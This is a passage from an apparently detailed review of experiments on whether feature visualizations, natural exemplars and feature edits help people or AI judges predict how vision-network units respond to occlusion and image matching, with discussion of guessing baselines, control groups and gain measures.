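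This variation could mean that feature visualizations are very useful for some units and useless for others. In the workshop version, Zimmermann and colleagues report that for a few units people did about 20 points better with visualizations than without, and they take this as a sign that participants used the images. The final paper does not include this argument, which was not strong because the difference between two scores based on 50 answers each has a margin of error of about 19 points. With 18 units and four kinds of reference image to compare with the baseline, a few 20-point gaps would probably appear even if every unit benefited equally.

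The results for individual photographs are noisier still. With five answers per condition, the score for a pair of query images can only be a multiple of 20%. Zimmermann and colleagues found large differences between the ten image sets for the same unit, which they attribute partly to the small number of participants. Some of the variation is probably real, since the photographs that strongly activate one unit can look very different. For example, a patch can completely hide a small, compact object but not a texture that fills the whole picture.

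### Larger differences in activation

Zimmermann and colleagues expected the task to be easier when the two copies differed more in activation. To test this, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the relative activation difference and accuracy across pairs of query images. The correlation is 1 if accuracy always rises with the difference and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

Accuracy did tend to rise, but the trend was much stronger in the pooling branch of the network than in the 3×3 branch. The correlations for the five conditions ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 in the pooling branch and from about 0.05 to 0.24 in the 3×3 branch. Zimmermann and colleagues do not explain why the branches differ. Each accuracy comes from only five people, so random error weakens the measured correlations, and the true ones are probably higher in both branches.

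These correlations do not show that a larger difference makes any given unit easier. They combine nine units per branch, and some units with larger differences may also have more recognizable features. For example, the yellow-black unit could strengthen the trend in the pooling branch even if it was easy for some other reason.

The trend was nearly as strong for people who saw no reference images, with a correlation of 0.43 in the pooling branch, compared with 0.49 for people who saw feature visualizations. People could therefore do better on these trials without knowing anything about the unit. When one part of a photograph accounts for most of the activation, that part may often stand out anyway, so a participant can choose the copy that leaves it visible.

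## How much can people guess without any explanation?

In the 2021 experiment, people who saw no reference images still chose correctly 60% of the time, because the photograph gives clues. If one patch covers a dog and the other covers sky, most people will guess that covering the dog lowers the unit's activation more. They will usually be right, because a network trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs is more likely to have units that respond to dogs than to sky.

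Every score in these experiments therefore includes some guessing. The amount depends on the photographs, the units and where the patches are placed. In some versions of the task, guessing alone is nearly enough to do the task.

### Four strategies that ignore the unit

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well someone would do by applying one simple rule to all 180 photographs, knowing nothing about the units.

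| Strategy | Choose the copy whose patch... | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Center | is farther from the middle of the picture | 49% |
| Primary object | hides less of the most prominent object | 63 ± 1% |
| Pixel variance | covers the more uniform area | 63% |
| Predicted gaze | covers the area people are less likely to look at | 61% |

The center strategy is based on the idea that important objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph. It does no better than chance, perhaps because the main object is often off-center. Participants in the no-reference group don't seem to have used it, since their answers agreed with it no more than expected by chance (a kappa of −0.04).

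For the variance strategy, the computer measures how much the pixels under each patch vary, using their standard deviation. Blue sky scores low, and fur or leaves score high. This strategy does not recognize objects, yet it does as well as people who label the main object by eye. One reason may be that each patch takes the average color of what it covers, so a patch over clear sky hardly changes the image and is unlikely to change the activation much.

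The gaze strategy is the saliency rule from the comparison of people's answers. It uses the model DeepGaze IIE to estimate how likely people are to look at each point in the intact photograph, then adds up the probabilities under each patch. People without reference images agreed more with this strategy (0.32) than with the variance strategy (0.18), so they probably relied more on what stood out to them than on the amount of detail.

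For the primary-object strategy, three of the researchers looked at each pair of copies and marked the one in which the most prominent object was more hidden. The analysis took the other copy as the answer. The researchers also flagged photographs with no clear main object, and for these the computer replaced their choices with random ones. This affected 58 of the 180 photographs, as many ImageNet pictures show several things at once.

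The 63% for this strategy is the average of the three researchers' separate scores. Zimmermann and colleagues also report that a majority vote of the three would score 70 ± 2%. If the 58 unclear photographs are treated as coin flips, a score of 70% means that the vote was right on about 80% of the photographs with a clear main object, so knowing the main object helps a lot in those photographs.

The crowd's 67% with feature visualizations is better compared with the 63% than with the 70%. The 67% is an average over individuals, while the 70% comes from a majority vote, which cancels out some individual mistakes. A majority vote among people who saw feature visualizations would probably have beaten 67% too. Compared with the 63%, feature visualizations are four points ahead, and Zimmermann and colleagues conclude from this that their benefit is limited.

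The four-point gap between 63% and 67% is only a rough estimate. With only 180 photographs, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about seven points, although some of that error cancels out when people and strategies are compared on the same photographs. The ± figures in the table and for the majority vote reflect only the randomness of the coin flips. Also, 63% is the score of the best of four strategies, and a participant could not have known in advance which one would work. Still, the results show that a person could get most of the way from 50% to 67% without learning anything about the unit.

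### When guessing is almost enough

People guessed far better when Fel and colleagues first tried the occlusion-prediction task for their own study in 2023. In their pilot with 42 people, the control group, which saw no visualizations, was right on 83% of the trials.

The pilot placed patches the same way as the 2021 study, but its units came from the output layer, where each unit is the network's score for a whole category, such as peacock. A photograph that strongly activates the peacock unit is likely to have a peacock as its obvious subject, so the most damaging patch covers the bird and the least damaging one often covers background. Fel and colleagues describe this task as trivial. The 2021 study's units came from the middle of a network, where many units respond to textures or parts of objects, so the most prominent thing in the photograph was a less reliable guide to which patch would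 do more damage.

A control score of 83% means an explanation can add at most 17 percentage points. Even an excellent visualization method could not score much higher than a poor one, and both methods' high scores would be weak evidence that the visualizations helped.

Fel and colleagues therefore changed the placement for their main experiment. They kept the first patch where it lowered the activation most, but put the second on an object of another category in the same photograph, or on a different part of the same object. For example, one of their categories is "muzzle", and a photograph might show a dog wearing one. If the second patch covered the wall behind the dog, as it might under the original placement, anyone could guess the answer. Under the new placement, it might cover the dog's ears, which gives a participant who doesn't know that the unit responds to muzzles much less information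 to guess from.

The new placement can only reduce the difference in activation between the two copies or leave it the same, because the original second position was the one that kept the activation highest. It also depends on someone's judgment about what counts as another object or part, whereas the 2021 search was automatic. Accuracy under the two placements is therefore not directly comparable, even for the same unit and photograph. But the new placement better tests whether people know which thing in a picture matters, since both copies now hide something that a person might plausibly choose.

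### Guessing in the matching task

The matching task has a similar problem. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it in the version from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). In that version, participants see nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs activates it more. The 2023 study treated 50% as the score expected from guessing.

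Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These say almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50% if the task measured only their understanding of the unit. They did better than that for both networks tested:

| Network | Participants | Trials | Accuracy with uninformative images | 95% confidence interval |
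|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the picture into tiles and compares them with one another.

The participants could still see the weakly activating images, which let them answer by elimination. In one example, these images include corn. If one of the new photographs also shows corn, a participant can reject it and choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Elimination uses information about the unit, but researchers usually mean something else when they say someone understands a unit.

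Elimination worked better for ResNet-50, which raised its raw score relative to ViT-B/32's. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting what people scored with uninformative images leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 (27 in the paper), which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

The data are strong enough to show that guessing levels differ between the two networks, but not that their ranking reverses after the correction. The two control scores differ by 6.4 points, with a margin of error of about three. After the correction, ViT-B/32 leads by about three points, which is no more than the uncertainty in the control scores alone. The 83% and 80% scores are also uncertain, and most of the differences between networks in the 2023 study were not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that the raw scores could not show which of the two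 networks was easier to understand.

### Clicking instead of choosing

Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice between two photographs with a task that uses only one, so participants can't answer by eliminating the wrong photograph. Participants see an explanation of a feature and one new photograph, and click where they think the feature responds most. In a second task, other participants describe the feature in words.

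The features are sparse autoencoder features, not single channels. Each explanation has a feature visualization made with the method of Fel and colleagues, nine natural exemplars, and a heatmap for each exemplar that marks where the feature responds. A method called RISE makes the heatmaps by repeatedly hiding random parts of a picture and recording how the response changes. The answer key is a RISE heatmap of the new photograph, and participants do not see this heatmap.

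Scoring the click takes some care. Some features respond to a small spot and others to half the picture, so the same click can be impressive for one and easy for another. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is then:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[8pt] 0.5 + 0.5 \, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

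A click on the weakest spot scores close to 0, one on a spot of average strength scores 0.5, and one on the strongest spot scores 1. For example, suppose someone clicks on a spot that is stronger than 90% of the pixels. If the feature responds over a wide area and its average is above 50% of the pixels ($p_\mu = 0.5$), the click scores 0.9. If the feature is concentrated in a small area and its average is above 80% of the pixels ($p_\mu = 0.8$), the same click scores 0.75, because a good click would be closer to the peak.

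Random clicks would not generally average 0.5, although Colin and colleagues call that the chance level. The expected score for random clicks is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 for the widespread feature in the example and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Scores are still comparable across features in one sense, since 0.5 always means a click on a spot of average strength.

They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs in the traditional way. The other four are *foundation models*, which learn from very large collections of images, in some cases paired with text, and serve as a starting point for many different tasks. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had about 13,400 responses from 377 people across the clicking and describing tasks. The table gives the median click score for each network, along with the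 score when a different heatmap method, HSIC, provides the answer key:

| Network | Type | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Traditional | 0.860 | 0.738 |
| ViT-S | Traditional, smaller | 0.803 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 0.714 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 0.710 | 0.649 |

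All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is the fair comparison because it is about the same size. People's written descriptions also fitted the images better for ViT-B's features than for the foundation models' features, and different people's descriptions of ViT-B's features agreed more with each other.

The size of the gap depends on the heatmap method. ViT-B leads DINOv3 by more than six points (on a 100-point scale) with RISE but by less than two with HSIC, and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth. ViT-B stays first and SigLIP and DINOv2 stay in the bottom two with both methods, so those results are more trustworthy than the order in the middle.

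Networks that were better at recognizing ImageNet categories did not have features that were easier to locate. Networks whose features had more concentrated responses did tend to have higher click scores (rank correlation 0.91), but with only six networks, this is suggestive at best. The scoring formula probably does not explain the correlation, since it tends to give random clicks lower scores when a feature is concentrated.

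People's confidence was a poor predictor of click score. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which had the lowest click score of all.

Participants in the click task can't answer by elimination, but they can still make the kind of guesses that gave 60% in the occlusion experiment. Someone with no explanation could click on the most prominent object and often hit a strong spot on the heatmap. Colin and colleagues don't describe a group that clicked without an explanation, so nobody knows how much of the 0.86 for ViT-B comes from such guesses, or whether guessing works equally well for all six networks. All participants also saw the feature visualization, the exemplars and the heatmaps together, so the scores cannot isolate the visualization's contribution.

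### Why the gain matters more than the score

An earlier experiment shows that raw scores can be misleading. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) taught people to predict how a network would classify pictures. During training, some people saw explanations, such as GradCAM heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture behind the network's decision. Nobody saw explanations during the test. In the last of three sessions, people who had trained with GradCAM scored 84.1% on telling huskies from wolves and 82.4% on classifying leaves, in both cases by predicting the network's answer. These similar scores don't show that the heatmaps were equally useful for both tasks, because people may have been better at one than the other without them.

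But people who had trained without explanations scored 62.9% on the dogs and 78.6% on the leaves, so the heatmaps added 21 points on the dogs and only about four on the leaves. The leaf task was easier to learn from the pictures and the network's outputs alone.

Another control group in the same experiment saw heatmaps that marked whatever was eye-catching in the picture, regardless of the network's decision. They scored 61.4% and 80.2% on the two tasks, within two percentage points of the people with no explanation, so in these tasks an extra picture didn't help just by making people look more carefully.

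The 2021 occlusion experiment has no equivalent group. Its no-reference participants saw less on the screen, spent less time and went through looser checks than the other participants, so the seven-point gain from feature visualizations could partly reflect those differences. A group that saw feature visualizations of the wrong unit would have had the same screen and checks as the group that saw the right ones. If it had also scored 67%, the gain would not have depended on which unit the visualizations showed.

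This kind of control is easy to add when a language model replaces the participants. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model read captions of small parts of an image and predict how strongly a sparse autoencoder feature responds to each part. In one setup, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.35. It fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions, so nearly all of the 0.35 is an improvement over guessing.

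When guessing does contribute, researchers also have to decide how to measure the gain. The simplest way is to subtract the control score. Colin, Fel and colleagues divide by it instead, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same ratio. A third way follows from the assumption that people either know an answer or guess it. If $a$ is the accuracy with an explanation and $b$ the accuracy without one, the share of otherwise missed answers that the explanation supplies is:

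$$k = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

For feature visualizations in 2021, this gives $(0.67 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or about 18%. In the pilot of Fel and colleagues, the same seven-point gain, from 83% to 90%, would close 41% of the gap to a perfect score.

The choice of measure can change a conclusion. In the matching task, ViT-B/32 leads ResNet-50 by about three points under subtraction and by 1.49 to 1.38 under division. But the two networks are nearly tied on the share of missing answers supplied, at 56.9% for ViT-B/32 and 57.5% for ResNet-50. None of these measures is right for every purpose, and all need a control score from the same photographs and units.

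## What does predicting an intervention test that matching images does not?

Natural exemplars and feature visualizations were equally useful in the occlusion task, but when Zimmermann and colleagues ran the matching task on the same website, people scored 84% with natural exemplars and 65% with feature visualizations. This is likely because people can match whole photographs by anything that usually accompanies the feature a unit responds to, whereas to predict the effect of a patch they need to know which part of the photograph affects the unit's response. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

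### The matching task

In their matching task, Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated a unit, then had people choose between one near the top and one from the bottom 20. As in the 2023 version of the task, participants also saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. In the synthetic condition, all 18 were synthetic, and a computer generated the weakly activating ones by minimizing the unit's activation.

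The weakly activating images can help people narrow down the feature, for example when the strongly activating images show round things and the weakly activating ones show angular things. They also let people answer by elimination, and a few participants reported doing this.

The first laboratory experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and 45 units. Borowski and colleagues picked 36 units at random and nine that looked easy to interpret. People scored 92 ± 2% with natural images, 82 ± 4% with synthetic images and close to 50% with no reference images. They were more confident with natural images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. People also scored higher with natural images on the nine hand-picked units, so the random choice of units does not explain the difference.

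Borowski and colleagues then varied how many reference images people saw, in a second experiment with 23 participants and 80 units. With a single strongly activating image, people scored 73 ± 4% if it was natural and 64 ± 5% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91 ± 3% if the images were natural and 72 ± 4% if they were synthetic. Extra images helped in both conditions, but natural ones helped more. The 10 participants who were experts did no better than the others.

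Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 260 participants and nine of the original units, one from the 3×3 branch of each layer. Participants scored 84 ± 3% with natural images and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones, a gap about twice as large as in the first laboratory experiment. The same nine units make up half of those in the occlusion experiment, which makes the two tasks easier to compare.

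### How much of the lead disappeared?

Natural exemplars led by 19 points in the online matching task, with a margin of error of about four points. In the occlusion task, their lead was zero, with a margin of about five. This 19-point drop has a margin of about seven, so it is far too large to be explained by chance.

However, the occlusion task left much less room for a lead. Natural exemplars raised accuracy there by only seven points, from 60% to 67%. In the matching task they probably raised it by about 34 points, if people without reference images would have scored 50% online as they roughly did in the laboratory. On the same assumption, feature visualizations raised it by 15 points, or 44% as much. If they had also been 44% as helpful as natural exemplars in the occlusion task, their gain would have been:

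$$7 \times \frac{65 - 50}{84 - 50} \approx 3 \text{ points}$$

People would then have scored about 63% with feature visualizations, four points lower than with natural exemplars. An experiment with a five-point margin of error could easily miss a gap of that size. So the lead of natural exemplars clearly shrank in percentage points, but they may still have helped more relative to how much either kind of image could help.

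### Why whole photographs are easier to tell apart

Two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's ranking usually differ in almost everything. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Its strongly activating photographs show dogs, along with fur, collars and lawns. A participant who notices only the dogs will choose the query photograph with a dog in it and usually be right.

A short calculation shows how far this can go. Call anything that tends to accompany the feature a correlate. It could be a breed, a habitat or a colour. Let $q_s$ be the chance that the strongly activating query photograph contains the correlate, and $q_w$ the chance that the weakly activating one does. If only one photograph contains it, the participant chooses that one. Otherwise the participant guesses. If the two chances are independent, the expected accuracy is:

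$$q_s(1 - q_w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[q_s q_w + (1 - q_s)(1 - q_w)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q_s - q_w)$$

If 90% of the strongly activating photographs show a dog and 10% of the weakly activating ones do, the participant will be right 90% of the time by looking for dogs, without learning anything about eyes. People scored about the same with natural images in the laboratory.

In the occlusion task, the breed and the habitat are the same in both query images, so $q_s$ equals $q_w$ and the formula gives 50%. A participant can beat that only by knowing or guessing which part of the photograph the unit responds to. Knowing that the unit responds to photographs of dogs still helps if one patch covers the dog and the other covers the lawn, but not if both cover parts of the dog.

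*Feature Visualization* gives real examples of this ambiguity. The photographs that activate one unit in layer mixed4a suggest that it responds to animals' faces, while its optimized image suggests snouts. For another unit, the photographs suggest clouds, while the optimized image suggests anything fluffy. These differences would rarely matter in a matching task. Most photographs of an animal's face include its snout, so people would nearly always choose the same photograph whether they thought the unit responded to faces or to snouts.

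### A unit for eyes and a unit for faces

The earlier example of one unit for dogs' eyes and another for dogs' whole faces shows more exactly what a patch can reveal. Suppose that both units have an activation of 10 for a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and that the muzzle contributes more to the face unit's activation than the eyes do. Covering different parts of the photograph might then give these activations:

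| What the patch covers | Eye unit | Face unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Eyes | 3 | 7 |
| Muzzle | 10 | 4 |
| Lawn | 10 | 10 |

In a matching task, the participant might see this photograph next to one of a truck. The dog is the right answer for both units, so the participant could score high without being able to tell the units apart.

Now suppose the participant sees two copies of the dog photograph, one with the eyes covered and one with the muzzle covered. The eye unit is more active when the muzzle is covered (10 against 3), and the face unit is more active when the eyes are covered (7 against 4). Someone who thinks both units respond to dogs has no reason to pick different copies for the two units, and anyone who picks the same copy for both gets only one of the two answers right. Feature visualizations should help most on questions like this, if they show an eye for one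 unit and a whole face for the other.

Some pairs of patches don't pose such a question. If one patch covers the eyes and the other covers the lawn, the copy with the covered lawn is correct for both units, and knowing that they respond to dogs is enough. Zimmermann and colleagues placed the patches where they gave the lowest and highest activations. For the face unit, this puts one patch on the muzzle and the other away from the face, so the question is easy. For the eye unit, the second patch could go anywhere that leaves the eyes visible, including the muzzle. The 2021 experiment therefore probably mixed questions about parts with questions about whole objects, and someone would have to sort the 180 pairs by hand to count each kind. Fel and colleagues later placed the patches in a way that makes the easy questions rarer.

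The patch also has to be small enough to cover the eyes or the muzzle alone. A square 40% as wide as the picture can do that in a close-up of a dog's face, but in a photograph of the whole dog it would usually cover both, and the two units would respond in much the same way. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover what drives a unit.

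### Tested and untested explanations

The two tasks differ in more than their query images, so the lead could have shrunk for several other reasons. The researchers' experiments rule out one of these and make some others less likely.

Careless crowd workers are not the reason, because natural images won by 19 points with crowd workers too.

Participants in the occlusion task saw no weakly activating reference images, which could explain part of the change. But leaving those images out didn't remove the lead of natural images in Borowski and colleagues' comparison. Natural images were ahead in all four displays, including the two without weakly activating images, and led by nine points when participants saw only one strongly activating image.

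The occlusion task may also be harder, which would push all scores together, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the tie between feature visualizations and natural exemplars very well. In a 2023 matching experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two networks by using query photographs with less extreme activations. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile, so it activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs did. Accuracy with natural exemplars fell sharply, and accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to 50%. The added difficulty removed nearly all the benefit of feature visualizations, whereas in the occlusion task they helped as much as natural exemplars did. However, the two experiments used different networks, and the visualization method was originally tuned for the older one.

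Photographs may also be easier to compare with other photographs than synthetic images are. Borowski and colleagues considered the objection that this gives natural images an unfair advantage. They replied that these explanations are meant to help people understand how units respond to natural images, and that researchers often present not having to look natural as a strength of feature visualizations, because it supposedly lets them show a feature more precisely. The advantage should exist in the occlusion task too, since the query images there are also photographs. The tie is therefore evidence against this explanation, but only weak evidence, because the experiment could have missed a lead of a few points.

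The tasks also differed in feedback, which could matter. Laboratory participants learned after every matching trial whether they were right, and some said this helped them find new strategies. In the occlusion task, people received feedback only during practice. Neither study measured how feedback affects the gap between natural and synthetic images.

The remaining explanation, which is based on correlates, could hold even though the reference photographs in the occlusion experiment seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query photograph. Borowski and colleagues chose their photographs in a similar way, so people in the matching task probably couldn't rely on identical labels either. But they could still have matched many photographs by broad category, because ImageNet has separate labels for more than 100 breeds of dog. A participant would see a beagle and a husky simply as two dogs,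 even though their labels differ.

Even if correlates explain why natural exemplars lost their lead, feature visualizations may not show causes. The lead could have disappeared because natural exemplars no longer offered a shortcut, without feature visualizations becoming any more useful. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could keep the matching task but use two photographs so alike that most shortcuts disappear. A recent study did something similar, with an AI model in place of the participants.

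### Different features with nearly identical top images

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe sparse autoencoder features that are active in the same regions of nearly identical images but encode different properties. In one example, one feature encodes whether a pattern is present and the other encodes how dense it is. A person who sees only the top images cannot tell which feature is which.

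Their solution is to change a feature inside the network and turn the result back into a picture. They use two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which describe each of a picture's 256 tiles with 1,024 numbers. A sparse autoencoder then describes each tile using about 32 active features out of 16,384. To edit feature $k$ in tile $p$, Gu and colleagues calculate:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

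$h_p$ stands for the tile's original numbers, $z_{p,k}$ is the feature's activation in that tile, and $w_k$ is the feature's direction. The researcher chooses $\gamma$, where 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. If the activation is 5, setting $\gamma$ to 0 subtracts five times the direction from the tile's numbers. The formula changes only the chosen feature's contribution. Replacing the whole tile with the autoencoder's reconstruction would be simpler, but would add the autoencoder's errors on everything else.

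The edit applies only to the tiles where the feature is most active, using as few as needed to account for at least 80% of its total activation, but never fewer than four. The edited numbers pass through the rest of the network, and a separate decoder, trained to reconstruct pictures from such numbers, produces an image. Gu and colleagues compare the images produced with the feature weakened and strengthened. One feature's top images suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but they also fit the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white, which favours the pale-feather reading.

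To measure whether these reconstructions help, Gu and colleagues gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, a matching task. The model saw an explanation of a feature and two natural photographs, then predicted which photograph activates the feature more. The photographs in each pair were more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, as measured by the network's own description of them. But one activated the feature at least six times as strongly as the other. There were 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each combination of network and image collection. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds, and Cars contains photographs of cars. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent:

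| Images and network | Text description | Top images | Top images and edits | Top and low-activating images | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
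| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

With top images alone, the model scored 61% to 67% on birds and cars. People in the earlier matching tasks scored 84% to 92% with natural exemplars, when the two photographs came from opposite ends of the ranking and had little in common. We would expect this gap if many correct answers in ordinary matching come from correlates. The gap is only weak evidence of that, because the judge, the networks and the features all differed, and people also saw weakly activating images.

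Low-activating images helped much more than edits did. Adding them to the top images raised accuracy by an average of five points across the eight rows, and adding the edits as well raised it by only one more. Most of the gains from that second step are about as large as their margins of error, but seven of the eight are positive, so the edits probably help a little. Accuracy fell only for ImageNet with DINOv3, from 76.9% to 76.2%. Adding edits to the top images without the low-activating ones lowered accuracy there by more than three points. ImageNet's categories differ in more obvious ways than bird species do, so the top images may already be informative enough there.

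The benefit of the edits was also hard to put into words. In a smaller test with 200 features, the model summarized the images in one sentence, then judged from that sentence alone. Adding edits to the top- and low-activating images left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 67.1% compared with 67.3%. When the model could see the images, adding the edits raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%.

These results do not show that people can predict interventions, because the judge was an AI model and was asked about unedited natural photographs. The judge saw the effects of edits as part of the explanation but was never asked to predict them. The edits were also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructed images back into the network, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random changes.

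Other evidence suggests that top images can mislead AI models about features. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe sparse autoencoder features using either the five photographs that activate each feature most, or a blank white image while the researchers added the feature's direction to the network's internal activity. For one feature, the model described a bird perched on a branch amid blossoms when given the photographs, but thin, intertwined branches with berries when given the blank image. Nguyen and colleagues had raised the same question, whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch, in 2019.

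Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. When they gave the model whole photographs with the active regions highlighted, its descriptions named an animal for 42% to 48% of these features, depending on the network, although the blank-image method indicated the background. When they hid everything outside the active regions, the figure dropped to between 6% and 8%, so much of the error came from the rest of the scene. These percentages do not apply to features in general, because the researchers selected cases of strong disagreement. Overall, the blank-image method was less accurate than using photographs, and combining the two gave the best descriptions.

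*LINE* (2026) describes a check that is closer to the occlusion task. After a program labels a unit, an image-editing model removes the labelled object from a photograph and keeps the rest of the scene, and the researchers compare the unit's activations before and after. Unlike a square patch, the edit can follow the object's outline. But the editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves artifacts, so if the activation doesn't fall as expected, either the label or the edit could be at fault. The check also doesn't ask a person to predict anything, so it can help show whether a label is right, but not whether someone who reads the label could predict how the edit will change the activation.

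## Do newer visualization methods help people predict better?

The 2021 experiment used a visualization method published in 2017. Researchers have since asked people to make similar predictions using newer methods. The best evidence is for MACO, which at least doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no visualization and also beat the 2017 method. However, its developers tested it only on units that stand for named categories and didn't compare it with natural exemplars.

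### How MACO works

Fel and colleagues developed MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization) because the 2017 method works poorly on larger networks, where its images tend to fill up with fine, repetitive patterns that people can't interpret. When they used the 2017 method on a vision transformer, the images had far more fine detail than natural photographs do. They didn't see this problem with older networks.

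MACO treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from gradual shading across the whole frame to fine speckle. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. The 2017 method adjusts both. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural photographs and adjusts only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; a\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi})\big)$$

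Here $r$ stands for the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ for the phases and $a$ for the unit's activation. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into a picture. The optimization can no longer fill the picture with speckle, because it can't strengthen the waves that produce it. It can still produce shapes, which depend mostly on how the waves line up. Fel and colleagues cite experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

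The fixed magnitudes replace the penalty $R(x)$, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a weight $\lambda$. They are also a fairly mild way to make images look natural. An average of wave strengths contains no objects, so it can't add them to the image as a generator trained on photographs can.

MACO still doesn't produce the image that activates the unit most. At each step, it randomly crops the image and adds noise so that only robust patterns remain. In a test on one transformer, the images reached an average activation of 5.1 with cropping and noise and 11.7 without them, but the latter looked less natural. The 2017 method, with its own set of random changes, reached 3.2.

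Fel and colleagues also tried adding a transparency mask, which keeps the parts of the picture that the optimization works on most and makes the rest transparent. The mask should stop people from reading meaning into areas that hardly matter to the unit.

### The 2023 experiment

In September 2023, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw images made with the 2017 method, one saw MACO images with the mask, one saw MACO images without it, and the control group saw no visualizations. Participants who saw visualizations had four per trial, compared with nine reference images in 2021.

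The units came from the output layers of two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT). Fel and colleagues chose 19 categories, including peacock, llama, cowboy boot, broccoli and three breeds of dog. Each participant judged every category once for each of the three networks, for a total of 57 trials, and never saw the same photograph twice. As in 2021, participants chose between two copies of a photograph with a patch in different places. After their pilot, Fel and colleagues had moved the second patch to make guessing harder.

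Fel and colleagues excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which means they answered about 21 or fewer of the 57 trials correctly. Of 191 people guessing every time, only about six (around 3%) would score that low. Many of the 17 had therefore probably misunderstood the question, perhaps by picking the copy in which the patch hid the important part. Excluding them is reasonable, but the paper doesn't report which groups they came from. If one group lost more people than the others, the exclusions would have raised its score more.

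The remaining 174 people gave almost 10,000 answers. Fel and colleagues analyzed these in terms of *odds*, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Their statistical model adds up the influences on the natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{visualization} + \text{network} + \text{person} + \text{category}$$

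Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Including the person and the category keeps a group from looking better just because its members were unusually good at the task. The exponential of a gain in log-odds is the ratio of the odds, so a gain of 0.69 means the odds are $e^{0.69} \approx 2.0$ times as high.

| Visualization | Log-odds gain over control | Odds ratio | Accuracy for someone who would score 60% without it |
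|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

The last column only illustrates the size of the gains, since 60% is the control score from 2021.

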